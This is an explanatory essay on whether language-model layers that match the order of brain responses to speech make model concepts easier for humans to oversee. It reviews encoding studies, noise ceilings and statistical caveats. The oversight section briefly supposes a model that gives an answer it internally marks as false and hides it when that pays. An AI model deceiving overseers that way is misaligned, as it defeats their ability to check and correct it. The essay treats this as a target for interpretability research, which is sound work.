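# Does the match between brain and language-model hierarchies make model concepts easier to oversee?

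## How brain and model are compared, and what oversight needs

A language model is a computer program that predicts words from the words around them, usually the next word from those before it. As it processes a text, it produces long lists of numbers. Since the late 2010s, neuroscientists have used these numbers to predict brain activity in people listening to the same text, and the predictions are partly right. Several groups also report a hierarchy match, meaning that a model's later processing steps fit brain responses that come later, or brain areas that draw on longer stretches of speech.

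The match between brain and language-model hierarchies may matter for oversight, which means checking what an AI system is computing or aiming at and correcting it when needed. If a model handles language in the same order as a brain does, its internal concepts might resemble human ones, and people might then be able to read them. Each of these two steps needs its own evidence. Some researchers take the match as a sign that brains and models share a way of processing language, while others think it is largely superficial. The match could also be real but of little use to overseers. Choosing between these positions requires knowing what the experiments measure.

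### Layers and embeddings

To calculate with words, a program first replaces each one with a list of numbers, called its embedding. Older methods such as Word2Vec and GloVe give each word one fixed list, learned from the words that tend to appear near it in large collections of text. These embeddings are static, so "cold" gets the same numbers in "a cold drink" and "she caught a cold".

Current models start with a static list of numbers for each word and revise it in a series of steps called layers. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model that many brain studies use, has 48 layers and represents each word with 1,600 numbers at every layer. Within a layer, a step called attention mixes in information from earlier words, a second step transforms the result, and the layer adds the outcome to the numbers it received. The resulting embeddings are contextual, so the two uses of "cold" now have different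 lists, which change again at each layer.

"Deep" means only "late in the series of layers". Some influential studies roughly support reading depth as abstraction, with spelling and grammar in the early layers and meaning in the later ones. But *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* (Goldstein, Ham and colleagues, 2025) cites newer work in which a layer's function changes with the input and the length of the context.

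### What the recordings measure

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow. Active brain tissue uses oxygen, fresh blood flows in, and the scanner detects the change in each voxel, a block of tissue a few millimetres wide. The method covers the whole brain, but the blood arrives roughly four to eight seconds late, according to *Linguistics and human brain* (Zhang, Chai and colleagues, 2026). Speech is much faster. In *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023) analysed recordings in which the speakers averaged 2.54 words per second and the scanner took one image every 1.5 seconds, so each image spans about four words.

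Electrocorticography (ECoG) records brain activity through electrodes that surgeons place on the surface of the brain, with a resolution of milliseconds and millimetres. Only patients who need the surgery anyway, usually for epilepsy, can take part, and doctors decide where the electrodes go.

Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures neurons' magnetic fields from outside the head. It is as fast as ECoG and needs no surgery, but researchers must infer where a signal came from, with an error of millimetres to centimetres. It also largely misses activity on the crests of the brain's folds. Zhang and colleagues list the crests of the inferior frontal gyrus among these blind spots, which is a problem for language research because that gyrus contains Broca's area.

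Researchers can therefore compare the hierarchies by location, using fMRI to find which model layer fits each brain region, or by time, using ECoG or MEG to find which layer fits brain activity at each moment.

### One encoding study, step by step

The standard tool for comparing brain and model is the encoding model, a regression that predicts brain activity from the language model's embeddings. The ECoG study by Goldstein and colleagues is a good example.

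Nine epilepsy patients listened to a 30-minute podcast of about 5,000 words. At each electrode, the researchers measured the power of fast electrical activity (70 to 200 cycles per second), which rises and falls with the firing of nearby neurons. They then gave GPT-2 XL the transcript, with up to 1,023 preceding words as context, and stored the output of every layer for every word. They represented each word by the output (its embedding) at the position just before it, so that the embedding contained only information from words the listener had already heard.

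Each word's embedding has 1,600 numbers, and a regression with that many inputs can fit noise when the data cover only a few thousand words. The researchers therefore used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the embeddings vary most, and kept the top 50 directions. They did this separately for each layer so that no information passed between layers.

Next comes the regression. Most encoding studies use ridge regression:

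ŵ = argmin_w ‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖² = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

Here X has one row per word and one column per embedding number, y holds the recorded signal for each word at one electrode and one moment, and w holds the weights to be estimated. The first term is the squared prediction error, and the second penalises large weights in proportion to λ. A model with a larger λ fits the training data less closely but often predicts new data better. Caucheteux and colleagues tried ten values of λ between 0.1 and 100 million and chose the best one for each voxel, using only training data. Goldstein and colleagues first reduced each embedding to 50 numbers, then used ordinary least squares, which is the same formula with λ = 0.

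The researchers fitted a separate regression for each electrode, layer and time lag. The 161 lags ran from two seconds before the start of a word to two seconds after it, in steps of 25 milliseconds, and the signal at each lag was averaged over 200 milliseconds. They divided the words into ten parts, fitted the weights on nine and predicted the tenth, then rotated until every word had been predicted from weights fitted without its own recording. Researchers can hold out either a continuous stretch of the recording (a contiguous split) or scattered moments (a shuffled split). A shuffled split can inflate the scores because the neighbours of the held-out moments stay in the training data.

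Each electrode has a grid of 7,728 correlations between predicted and recorded activity, one for each combination of 48 layers and 161 lags. The researchers averaged these grids over the electrodes in a region and noted the lag at which each layer's correlation peaked. In this design, the hierarchy match is a second correlation, between a layer's number and the lag of its peak. It depends on the timing of the peaks but not their height, so the peaks can follow the order of the layers closely even when prediction is weak at every layer.

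The team picked electrodes that static GloVe embeddings could predict, which left 160. If they had picked electrodes because GPT-2 predicted them well, it would have been circular to then report that GPT-2 fits those electrodes.

The fMRI version differs mainly in how it handles time. Blood flow lags behind speech, and the lag varies across the brain, so researchers enter each embedding several times at different delays and estimate a weight for each copy. Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023), in *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, used delays of two, four, six and eight seconds. They fitted a separate encoding model for each combination of voxel and language-model layer, which makes it possible to compare layers at every location.

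### Brain scores and the noise ceiling

The correlation on held-out data is the brain score. A toy case with five held-out words shows how it works. Suppose the encoding model predicts activity of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the electrode records 2, 4, 1, 5 and 3. Both lists have a mean of 3. The deviations from the mean are −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 for the predictions and −1, 1, −2, 2, 0 for the recordings. Multiplied pair by pair and added up, they give 2 − 1 + 0 + 2 + 0 = 3. The squared deviations add up to 10 in each list. The brain score is then

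r = 3 / √(10 × 10) = 0.3

and its square, 0.09, is the share of the variance in the recordings that the predictions account for. A brain score of 0.3 thus leaves about 91% of the recorded variation unexplained, before any correction for noise.

The 9% assumes that the predictions can be rescaled first. Without rescaling, the five predictions fit worse than a constant guess of 3 (the squared errors sum to 14, against 10), but the correlation doesn't reflect this because it ignores scale. The number of words also affects how easily a score could arise by chance. With five words, about one random ordering in three would reach 0.3 or more. Goldstein and colleagues' main analysis used the 1,709 words that GPT-2 XL had predicted correctly. With that many independent words, the standard error of a correlation is only about 0.02, so even a small score can be far beyond chance.

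Much of the unexplained 91% may be noise that no model could predict: head movement, heartbeat, stray thoughts. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the best score any model could reach. Antonello and colleagues estimated it from a test story that each participant heard ten times, using

CC_max = 1 / √(1 + (1/N) × (NP/SP))

where N is the number of hearings that go into the average, SP is the power of the part of the signal that repeats from one hearing to the next, and NP is the power of the part that does not. Dividing the raw score by CC_max gives the normalised score.

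Suppose the noise in a voxel has nine times the power of the signal. With a single hearing, the ceiling is 1/√10, or about 0.32. A model with a raw score of 0.3 then reaches 95% of the ceiling and accounts for 90% of the explainable variance. If researchers average ten hearings, the ceiling rises to about 0.73, and a model with the same raw score accounts for only 17% of the explainable variance. So a raw brain score means little without its ceiling, and raw scores from different studies are hard to compare.

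Published scores vary accordingly. The best score in Caucheteux and colleagues' data, from 304 people who each heard 26 minutes of stories on average, was 0.23, which they put at 60% of the explainable maximum. If that percentage is a ratio of correlations, as their definition of the maximum suggests, the maximum was about 0.38 and the model captured about 36% of the explainable variance in its best region. Antonello and colleagues reached 0.82 in single voxels, using 20 hours of training data from each of three people, a much larger language model, and test responses averaged over ten hearings.

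The two teams estimated the ceiling differently. Caucheteux and colleagues predicted each listener's brain responses from the average of the other listeners' responses, so a response that is reliable but unique to one person counts as noise. They call this ceiling "one possible upper bound".

Testing on held-out data guards against overfitting but not against every error. Antonello and colleagues found one such error in their own pipeline, where the context given to the language model grew as the story went on. The embeddings therefore encoded how much time had passed since the story began. The fMRI signal in some voxels also drifts during about the first minute of a scan, so the regression could use context length to predict this drift, which is unrelated to language. This raised measured performance by up to 20%, mostly in early auditory areas. To avoid this, the team dropped the first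 100 seconds of each test story.

Researchers draw different conclusions from a high score, even without such errors. Antonello and colleagues write that a model which predicts brain responses accurately across many new stimuli "must use similar representations to the brain". *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*, a tutorial by Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant (2025), concludes only that some of the information in the embeddings is also present in the brain activity. An example from the tutorial favours this weaker conclusion. People watched short film clips, and researchers tried to predict their brain activity from labels for the objects and actions on screen. The labels predicted activity even in areas that respond to simple motion and contrast and do not sort things into categories. Certain objects tend to move in certain ways, so the labels carried information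 about motion. When the researchers added a direct measure of motion to the regression, the labels predicted only the category-selective areas. In language, word length, word frequency, grammar and meaning are also correlated, so a good score for one feature can come from another.

### Temporal receptive windows

The other half of the hierarchy match is an ordering of brain areas by their temporal receptive windows. An area's window is the length of time before a response during which incoming information can still affect that response. The term is an analogy to the receptive field in vision, the part of the visual scene that affects a given neuron. In their 2008 paper *A hierarchy of temporal receptive windows in human cortex*, Hasson, Yang and colleagues looked for these windows by showing people silent films forward, backward and cut into reordered pieces.

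Three years later, Lerner, Honey and colleagues did the same with speech in *Topographic Mapping of a Hierarchy of Temporal Receptive Windows*. They took a seven-minute story told on stage and made four altered versions: one with its 608 words in random order (0.7 seconds each on average), one with its 69 sentences reordered (7.7 seconds), one with its 11 paragraphs reordered (38 seconds), and one played backward. Eleven people heard each version in an fMRI scanner. For every voxel, the researchers correlated each listener's activity over time with the average of the other listeners, which requires no language model. If an area follows the input, its activity rises and falls together in different people, and this correlation drops when the input loses the structure the area depends on.

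| Area | Listeners stopped responding alike when | Implied window |
|---|---|---|
| Early auditory cortex | never, even with the story backward | shorter than a word |
| Superior temporal gyrus, next to auditory cortex | the story ran backward | about a word |
| Posterior superior temporal gyrus | words were out of order | about a sentence |
| Temporo-parietal junction, precuneus | sentences were out of order | about a paragraph |
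| Medial prefrontal cortex | paragraphs were out of order | longer than a paragraph |

In the areas that lost consistency, activity fluctuated by the same amount in all versions of the story, but the agreement between listeners disappeared. Lerner and colleagues also put the brain responses to the reordered sentences back into the original order and compared them with responses to the intact story. In the posterior superior temporal gyrus the two agreed, so a sentence evoked much the same activity there whatever came before it. At the temporo-parietal junction only the restored paragraphs agreed with the intact story, and in medial prefrontal cortex none of the restored responses did. Blood flow changes too slowly for this check to work on short segments, so they left out sentences under six seconds, 46% of the total.

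*No evidence for differences among language regions in their temporal receptive windows* (Blank and Fedorenko, 2020) disputes part of this map. Lerner and colleagues compared the same coordinates across people, but a given coordinate may belong to the language network in one brain and to a neighbouring network in another. They also did not test whether the areas differed from each other, and an effect that is significant in one area but not in another does not show that the two differ. Blank and Fedorenko located the language regions in each of 19 people with a separate reading task, played them the same story in the same five versions, and tested whether the regions differed. The frontal and temporal language regions showed no difference in their windows, and all were sensitive to both word-level and sentence-level information.

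A null result from 19 people cannot rule out small differences. The large-scale order still holds, from auditory cortex through the language network to areas that process whole narratives, and *Information flow across the cortical timescale hierarchy during narrative construction* (Chang, Nastase and Hasson, 2022) continues to build on it. But the null result suggests that the order may be absent within the language network, where many of the comparisons with language models are made.

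Windows and lags are also different measurements, though they may well rise together. A window is how much of the preceding language affects an area's response, up to a paragraph or more. A lag is how long after a word the brain response best fits a given layer, at most two seconds in the ECoG study. The abstract of that study reports a correlation between model depth and the brain's "temporal receptive window", but Goldstein and colleagues measured the lag at which each layer's fit peaked and used the spread of those lags in a region as a stand-in for its timescale.

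The length of an area's window doesn't show what the area represents either. Lerner and colleagues give an example from vision, where two areas can have receptive fields of the same size even though one responds to faces and the other to objects. Likewise, when a model layer matches an area with a long window, the match suggests that both draw on a long context but doesn't show what they take from it.

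### What oversight needs

Neuroscience and AI safety use the word "alignment" differently. In neuroscience, model–brain alignment is the degree to which a model's internal numbers predict or resemble brain activity, and Zhang and colleagues use the word this way throughout their review. "Match" is a safer word for this sense. In AI safety, alignment means that a system's aims conform to what people want. The encoding procedure doesn't measure aims, so a system with harmful aims could process a podcast much as a listener does and get a high brain score.

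Oversight also requires knowing what a particular system is computing in a particular case. For example, an overseer might want to know whether a model internally marks its own answer as false while giving it. That concept must pass four tests to be useful.

1. People can locate it. There is some identifiable part of the model's activity, such as a direction in the numbers at a certain layer, that carries the concept.
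2. A person can describe it in words, for instance "active when the model's answer contradicts information it has stored".
3. The description predicts behaviour on new inputs. Given questions that played no part in writing it, a person can use it to say when the activity will appear and what the model will then do.
4. The description still holds in situations that matter for safety, such as unfamiliar subjects, high stakes, or cases where the model would gain from hiding the falsehood.

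A concept that passes the first three tests is usefully readable. The fourth test is separate because a description can work on thousands of ordinary questions and still fail in the rare case the overseer wanted it for.

A brain score does not directly address even the first test, because it is computed for a whole layer, or for the 50 components that stand in for one. Replacing those components with any 50 independent mixtures of them leaves the predictions of ordinary least squares unchanged, so the score cannot single out one mixture as the concept. The fitted weights do pick out the mixture that best follows each electrode's signal, but they do not describe it. In the film study, people had labelled every input by hand, so a researcher could see what a voxel responds to from a large weight on a label such as "person". The 1,600 numbers in a GPT-2 XL embedding have no labels, so researchers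 have to find out what they stand for by other means.

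## The view that models and the brain process language in the same order

Researchers who take the hierarchy match at face value hold that language models and the brain process a word in the same order. When a person hears a word, activity in the language areas passes through a series of states over a few hundred milliseconds, while a language model passes the word's embedding through a series of layers. On this view, earlier layers correspond to earlier states, so a model's layers can stand in for stages of comprehension that neuroscientists cannot yet describe directly.

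Part of the argument is that the two systems otherwise have little in common. Language models normally learn from text alone, without any brain data. GPT-2 and Llama 2 are transformers, a type of network that handles hundreds or thousands of words in parallel during training, while people hear words one after another. Goldstein and colleagues add that the training text would take a person hundreds or thousands of years to hear. Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, compare the resemblance to that between the wings of bats and birds, which evolved separately. If such different systems process language in the same order, that order probably comes from the structure of language or from an efficient way of handling it, rather than from an accident of engineering.

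### Early evidence from fMRI

The first studies matched models to brain areas. Jain and Huth (2018), in *Incorporating Context into Language Encoding Models for fMRI*, trained a three-layer network on more than 20 million words of Reddit comments. The network was an LSTM, an older type that reads one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. Six people listened to 11 stories, totaling over two hours, in an fMRI scanner. For each word, the researchers gave the network between 0 and 19 preceding words and used its embeddings to predict the fMRI recordings.

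Longer contexts gave better predictions at every layer, though the gains were small beyond 10 to 15 words. Replacing the true context with random words, or with a plausible context from another occurrence of the same word, made the predictions worse. This effect was smallest at the first layer and grew with depth, so the later layers depended more on context. Short contexts generally gave the best predictions for auditory cortex and long ones for higher language areas, which fits the temporal receptive windows that Lerner and colleagues had mapped with scrambled stories. *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* (2020) reports the same trend inside an LSTM, without any brain data. When two different contexts led into the same passage, the second layer was more sensitive to the difference than the first. Deeper model layers and brain areas with longer windows thus both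 depend on more context, which is the simplest reason to expect a match.

But in Jain and Huth's data, the layers did not map onto the brain in a simple sequence. All three layers predicted most voxels about equally well. Where they differed, the first and third layers better predicted auditory cortex, and the second, which is furthest from the network's input and output words, better predicted higher areas.

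Toneva and Wehbe (2019), in *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines) with natural language-processing*, tested four newer models on fMRI recordings of eight people and MEG recordings of three people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* one word at a time. In three of the models, embeddings built from ten words predicted activity in areas that respond only to connected text, while single-word embeddings mainly predicted activity in areas that also respond to isolated words. The effect of depth was again uneven. The deepest layers' predictions improved sharply as the context grew to about ten words, then got worse. For contexts of more than 15 words, the middle layers predicted brain activity best.

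Toneva and Wehbe also wanted to use the brain to interpret the models, an aim close to oversight. They reasoned that if a layer predicts activity in a region whose function is known, the layer shares information with that region, and the brain can be used to split a mixed embedding into parts that correspond to different processes. As a proof of concept, they showed that embeddings from the model ELMo predicted some of the same MEG activity as word length did, over visual cortex from about 100 milliseconds after a word appeared. The embeddings also predicted some of the same activity as part of speech did, over the left front of the head at about 200 milliseconds. They already knew that the embeddings contained both kinds of information, so the result validated the method but revealed nothing new about the model. The method is also limited by how precisely a region's function is known. For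 the higher areas, their map could support little more than describing a layer as one that "processes long-range context".

Caucheteux and colleagues looked for a hierarchy in what the brain predicts. For each word, they took an embedding from a 12-layer version of GPT-2 and added a "forecast window", the embeddings of seven upcoming words. The best window ended eight words ahead, about three seconds of speech, and raised brain scores by 23% on average. Random embeddings produced no gain, while continuations generated by GPT-2 produced a similar but smaller gain. The team took this as a sign that the listeners' brains were anticipating what came next.

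They then varied the layer that supplied the forecast. In the angular gyrus, a higher association area, the best forecast layer was on average 2.5 layers deeper than in Heschl's gyrus, the site of primary auditory cortex. Frontal areas also preferred forecasts that reached further ahead, though the two regions they cite differ by only 0.9 words. With 304 participants, even differences this small are statistically reliable. But the differences are indirect evidence for the hierarchy match, because the layer they varied supplied the added future words, not the embedding of the current word. Three seconds also covers only two fMRI images, which is a short span for a signal as slow as blood flow.

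### Deeper layers, later peaks

Brain images taken every second or two can show where a layer fits best, but not when it fits best during the processing of a single word. Goldstein and colleagues therefore compared layers with brain activity at different moments, using their ECoG recordings of nine patients who listened to a podcast. They looked at four regions: the middle superior temporal gyrus, near early auditory cortex; the anterior superior temporal gyrus, further forward; the temporal pole, at the tip of the temporal lobe; and the inferior frontal gyrus, which contains Broca's area. Seven of the nine patients had usable electrodes in these regions, 93 in all.

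| Region | Electrodes | Layer–lag correlation, words GPT-2 XL predicted | Layer–lag correlation, words it did not predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle superior temporal gyrus | 28 | no clear order (rank correlation −0.24) | −0.10 |
| Anterior superior temporal gyrus | 13 | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| Inferior frontal gyrus | 46 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Temporal pole | 6 | 0.93 | 0.57 |

In the inferior frontal gyrus, all 48 layers of GPT-2 XL predicted the recordings to some degree, with layer 22 predicting them best. Early layers were most accurate near the start of a word and later layers were most accurate afterwards, with a correlation of 0.85 between a layer's number and the time at which its accuracy peaked. In the temporal pole, the first layer peaked about 100 milliseconds before the word began and the last about 400 milliseconds after, a spread of more than half a second. The spread was smaller in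 the anterior superior temporal gyrus and smallest in the middle superior temporal gyrus. A 32-layer version of Llama 2, a newer model from Meta, gave similar results. *Author Correction* (Goldstein, Ham and colleagues, April 2026) changed only the drawing of one figure.

In the fMRI studies, different layers matched different places, whereas in the ECoG data, successive layers match activity at successive times within a single region. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that the local wiring of an area such as the inferior frontal gyrus may do over a few hundred milliseconds what a transformer does across its layers, which would make the brain more like a recurrent network, one that applies its steps repeatedly over time. They also found nearly the same average peak time in two subregions of the inferior frontal gyrus, 155 and 152 milliseconds. An order within regions is compatible with Blank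 and Fedorenko's finding that the language regions do not differ in their temporal receptive windows, a finding that would be harder to reconcile with an order across regions.

A model can fit a brain region well without matching the order of its processing. In the middle superior temporal gyrus, the model's middle layers predicted activity especially well, but the layers' peaks came in no clear order. Goldstein and colleagues attribute this to the region's role in processing speech sounds, which a model trained on text never receives.

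Since neighbouring layers resemble each other, the early and late layers might fit the brain only through what they share with layer 22, the best-fitting layer. To check, the team took each word's embedding at a given layer and subtracted its projection onto the same word's embedding at layer 22. The remainders still predicted activity in the inferior frontal gyrus, in the same order. This is a limited test because the subtraction removes only one of 1,600 directions for each word, and the same information could survive in the others in a rearranged form.

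### Does the order come from the previous word?

A peak before the start of a word needs an explanation, because the listener has not heard the word yet. The brain may be anticipating the word, or the peak may be left over from the previous word.

The study's design makes this second possibility serious. Each word's embedding comes from the position of the preceding word, so the first layer mostly encodes that preceding word. The last layer, which GPT-2 uses for its prediction, should mostly encode the word to come. The podcast averages one word every 360 milliseconds, so a peak 100 milliseconds before a word comes about 260 milliseconds after the start of the previous word, a normal delay for a response to that word. On this reading, early layers peak early because they encode an earlier word, and the hierarchy match shows only that people hear words in order.

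Goldstein and colleagues tested the simplest version of this idea. They blended the first and last layers in varying proportions,

x(α) = (1 − α)·x₁ + α·x₄₈, with α between 0 and 1,

so that the blends moved steadily from one end of the model to the other. Out of about a thousand blends they drew 46, sorted them by α, placed them between the real first and last layers, and repeated the lag analysis. They did this 10,000 times for each region and each set of words. The real layers gave a significantly higher correlation between depth and lag than the blends did (p < 0.01), so the actual middle layers contribute something that a straight-line mixture lacks. The control does not identify what that is. A path that bends on its way from the previous word to the next could also beat a straight one.

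A second check uses the 1,808 words that GPT-2 XL failed to predict, meaning that the correct word was not among its five best guesses. For these words, the model's last layer points mostly to the wrong word, so the order should weaken if it came only from a shift between the previous word and the next. The order disappeared in the anterior superior temporal gyrus, weakened considerably in the temporal pole, and barely changed in the inferior frontal gyrus. The previous-word explanation is therefore weakest for the inferior frontal gyrus, the region of the study's main claim, although a wrong guess can still share its grammar or part of its meaning with the right word. The explanation remains quite plausible for the anterior superior temporal gyrus. Goldstein and colleagues say that the timing of correlations alone can hardly separate anticipation from the lingering effects of earlier context.

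### Forty-eight layers are not 48 measurements

The p-value for the correlation of 0.85 is below one in a trillion, but it is valid only if the 48 layers are independent observations. They aren't, because each layer adds its output to the numbers it receives. Neighbouring layers therefore have similar embeddings, and their peaks will tend to fall at similar lags whatever the brain is doing.

By a rough calculation, if the 48 layers carry only as much independent information as eight would, a correlation of 0.85 has a p-value of about 0.008. If they carry only as much as five would, the p-value is about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Nobody has published how many independent layers the 48 are equivalent to in this dataset. Drift can also produce a strong correlation by chance. When each value in a list is a small random step from the last, the values often have a correlation of 0.6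 or more, positive or negative, with their position in the list.

Goldstein and colleagues ran a permutation test, comparing the real correlation with those from 100,000 shuffles of the layer numbers. This avoids assuming a particular distribution, but it does not account for the dependence between neighbouring layers. Shuffling destroys their similarity, so the shuffled lists are rougher than any real series of layers, and a smooth list too easily shows a stronger correlation than they do. The test appears to be lenient, because it also gave a p-value below 0.02 in the middle superior temporal gyrus, where the team sees no clear order and the rank correlation is slightly negative.

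Their linear mixed model is a better answer. It predicts the peak lag at each electrode as

lag = β₀ + β₁·layer + region + (aₑ + bₑ·layer) + (aₚ + bₚ·layer) + error

β₁ is the average change in peak lag from one layer to the next. The terms with subscript e give each electrode its own starting point and slope, and the terms with subscript p do the same for each patient. The uncertainty about β₁ now depends largely on how much the slopes differ between electrodes and between patients, and much less on how many layers the model has. The layer effect was significant (p < 0.001), so the overall trend is unlikely to come from a few electrodes or from counting similar layers many times.

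The mixed model estimates one slope for all the regions together, so it cannot confirm the order in any single region, and the 0.93 in the temporal pole still comes from only six electrodes. Seven patients are also a small sample for estimating how much people differ. Every electrode recorded responses to the same podcast, so a quirk of those 1,709 words could push all the slopes in the same direction. Only recordings of other listeners hearing other texts can rule that out.

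### Better models have a more brain-like order

If the match reflects a good way of processing language, better models should show more of it. *Contextual Feature Extraction Hierarchies Converge in Large Language Models and the Brain* (Mischler, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared 12 open models that each have about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), so size could not explain the differences between them. The researchers scored each model on tests of reading comprehension and common sense. Eight neurosurgical patients listened to 20 to 30 minutes of stories and dialogue while electrodes inside the skull recorded their brain activity, and 707 of the electrodes responded to speech.

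In this study, the researchers again used location, ordering the electrodes by their distance from primary auditory cortex and grouping them into 10-millimetre bins. For each bin, they calculated the centre of mass of the brain scores over a model's 32 layers, which is the layer around which the high scores cluster. The model's hierarchy score was the correlation between this layer and the bin's distance from primary auditory cortex.

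Models with better test results had higher brain scores (r = 0.92) and higher hierarchy scores (r = 0.79), and they reached their best fit at earlier layers (r = −0.81). When the models were compared with each other, without brain data, the five best were similar at the same depth, while the weaker ones needed more layers to reach similar embeddings. The match is therefore in the order of the steps, which can occur at different layers in different models. Layer 15 of one model may correspond to layer 20 of another, so a label for a layer in one model can't be applied to another by layer number alone.

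Context mattered too. When the researchers limited how many recent tokens (words or pieces of words) each model could use, the link between test results and hierarchy scores was significant only with 50 tokens or more. Full context also improved the fit more in the inferior frontal gyrus than in the auditory regions. *Do Large Language Models Think Like the Brain?* supports the same conclusion.

That 2025 study compared 14 models with fMRI recordings of people listening to a story, and again the better models had more brain-like hierarchies.

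Samuel Nastase, a co-author of the ECoG study by Goldstein and colleagues, raised several doubts in his *Open review of Mischler, Li and colleagues* (2024). The bins and layers used to calculate each hierarchy score are "clearly not independent samples", and binning smooths out variation, which probably inflates the correlation. He did not think this necessarily undermines the comparison between models, since every model goes through the same procedure. Straight-line distance is also a coarse measure of depth in the brain, because areas at the back of the temporal lobe and in the inferior frontal gyrus are far apart but connected by a thick bundle of fibres. Mischler, Li and colleagues also averaged brain activity over 100 milliseconds around the middle of each word, although some electrodes respond most clearly 300 to 400 milliseconds after a word starts.

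Mischler and colleagues partly answer the point about distance. When they ordered the electrodes by how quickly each one responded, the correlation between test results and hierarchy scores rose to 0.89. The correlation also held in two separate halves of the patient group (0.79 and 0.81), though each half has only four people. The 12 models are also not fully independent, because developers made two of them, XwinLM and LeoLM, by training Llama 2 further.

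### The same order in MEG

Raugel and colleagues add the new listeners and new text that the podcast study lacks. They compared 22 models with MEG recordings of three people who each listened to ten hours of audiobooks.

They also ran the regression in the opposite direction, predicting embeddings from brain activity. In the ridge formula, X now holds the signals from all the MEG sensors at one moment, and Y holds the word's embedding, reduced to 50 components. This regression measures how much of a layer's content can be read from the brain, whereas an encoding model measures how much of the brain's activity the layer accounts for. A layer could therefore do well on one measure and badly on the other.

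For each model, the team took nine layers, evenly spaced from 10% to 90% of its depth. They found the time around which each layer's score was at or near its maximum, then correlated these times with layer depth. They call this correlation the temporal score. With nine points, it must exceed about 0.67 to be significant.

In the main group of nine models, every temporal score was significant, and the lowest was 0.85, for GPT-2 XL. The headline figure of 0.99 is the correlation after averaging the peak times over the nine models. Averaging removes much of the scatter, so this figure overstates the correlation for a typical model. Two of the nine, Mamba and RecurrentGemma, are not standard transformers. They carry a compressed summary of the text forward, a little as an LSTM does, so the order does not depend on the transformer design. Untrained versions of the models did not show the order.

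The team then varied one factor at a time.

| What varied | Temporal score at one end | Temporal score at the other end |
|---|---|---|
| Size of model (Pythia family, same training data) | 0.44 with 14 million parameters (not significant) | 0.96 with 12 billion parameters |
| Context (Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters) | 0.19 with one word (not significant) | 0.93 with 1,000 words |
| Predictability of the words (Llama 3, 8 billion parameters) | 0.83 for the most surprising quarter | 0.92 for the most expected quarter |

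The gains from size and context level off. Most of the benefit of context came within the first 50 words, and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters did hardly better than one with three billion. The difference between surprising and expected words was not significant, which counts against the idea that the order comes from successful prediction alone. When the model is given only a single word, the order disappears, even though the word still passes through all the layers. The order therefore seems to depend on how a model combines a word with the words before it, as one would expect if the match is about temporal receptive windows. This result alone does not rule out a drift from earlier words to later ones.

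BERT and RoBERTa read in both directions, using the words after a given word as well as those before it, which a listener cannot do. Raugel and colleagues found that these models matched the brain recordings about as well as the others did, but had much lower temporal scores. The middle superior temporal gyrus also showed a good fit without a clear order. A high brain score is therefore not evidence of a shared order, and a study has to measure the order separately.

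The MEG results counter some of the statistical objections. Nine spaced layers overlap less than 48 adjacent ones. Random drift would produce falling sequences about as often as rising ones, yet the sequences rose in all nine models. But the nine models were trained on similar kinds of text, and the team compared them all with recordings from the same three people, so they are not nine independent confirmations. The team averaged over participants to reduce noise and could not compute error bars across people, although it reports similar findings within each of the three. It is also unclear whether size and context matter in themselves or because they make a model better at language. Skill at language correlated with the temporal score when context varied, but not when size did.

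Two further studies extend the pattern beyond text. *How does longer temporal context enhance multimodal narrative video processing* (Oota, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) compared fMRI recordings of four people watching films with models that process video and sound. Clips of three to six seconds gave the best fit in perceptual and early language areas, while longer clips gave the best fit in areas that integrate a story, and the models' layers showed a corresponding order. Tech Xplore's *Human brain and AI speech recognition decode speech in similar step-by-step stages* describes work from Columbia University and others in which stages of a speech-recognition system correspond to activity in particular brain regions. However, *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found no such order of layers across languages.

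The combined evidence for some shared order is fairly good, and stronger than the evidence for any particular correlation. The shared order appears in both electrode and MEG recordings, across different listeners and texts, and with the regression run in either direction. It also depends on training. The number of distinct steps in this order is much less certain.

### Features with names did not show the order

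One result in the podcast study bears directly on oversight. Goldstein and colleagues wanted to know whether the traditional levels of linguistics would show the same progression as the layers of a model. They represented every word in four ways:

- **Sounds:** 33 yes-or-no features for each speech sound, such as whether the vocal cords vibrate.
- **Word parts:** which of the podcast's 1,042 morphemes (the smallest units of meaning, such as "un-" or "-ing") the word contains.
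- **Grammar:** the part of speech of the word and of up to three words connected to it in the sentence.
- **Meaning:** 96 numbers from a small language-processing program trained to recognise names of people, places and other entities.

They reduced each set to 50 components and ran the same regressions. Each set predicted brain activity to some extent, though less well than the model's embeddings did. But the peaks did not follow the expected order from sound to meaning (p > 0.1).

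The order appears in embeddings whose numbers have no labels, but not in the features, most of which are labeled. If those features had shown the order, each stage would have come with a description, and that description might have applied to the matching model layers. A person who knows that layer 30 corresponds to a later moment in comprehension than layer 10 still doesn't know what either layer represents.

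However, the negative result is weak evidence because there are only four levels. If the team correlated level with lag as it did for the layers, even a correlation of 0.9 would not be significant in a two-sided test. The meaning features also come from a trained network, so people cannot interpret them individually. Goldstein and colleagues stress that the features could be built in other ways, and they released the data so that others can try.

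There is some reason to think that better features would succeed. Gwilliams, Marantz and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical dynamic coding coordinates speech comprehension in the human brain*, recorded people listening to audiobooks and tracked a hierarchy of features from sound to meaning. Each feature moved through a series of different activity patterns over time, and the abstract ones moved more slowly than the sensory ones. So features that people can name have an orderly time course in the brain. For this to make a model easier to read, researchers would still have to show that its layers follow the same time course because they carry those features. Goldstein and colleagues list how the sequence they found relates to the structures linguists can describe as a critical question for future work.

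## The view that the match is superficial

Sceptics accept that a language model's embeddings can predict brain activity, but they doubt that this reveals much about how people process language. Brain signals change slowly, sentences have beginnings and ends, and some stretches of speech contain more words than others. A regression can use these regularities to predict brain activity without using grammar or meaning. If they account for most of the predictive accuracy, the layer that predicts best need not correspond to any stage of comprehension. Some sceptics also question whether the brain's language areas form a sequence that a model's layers could match.

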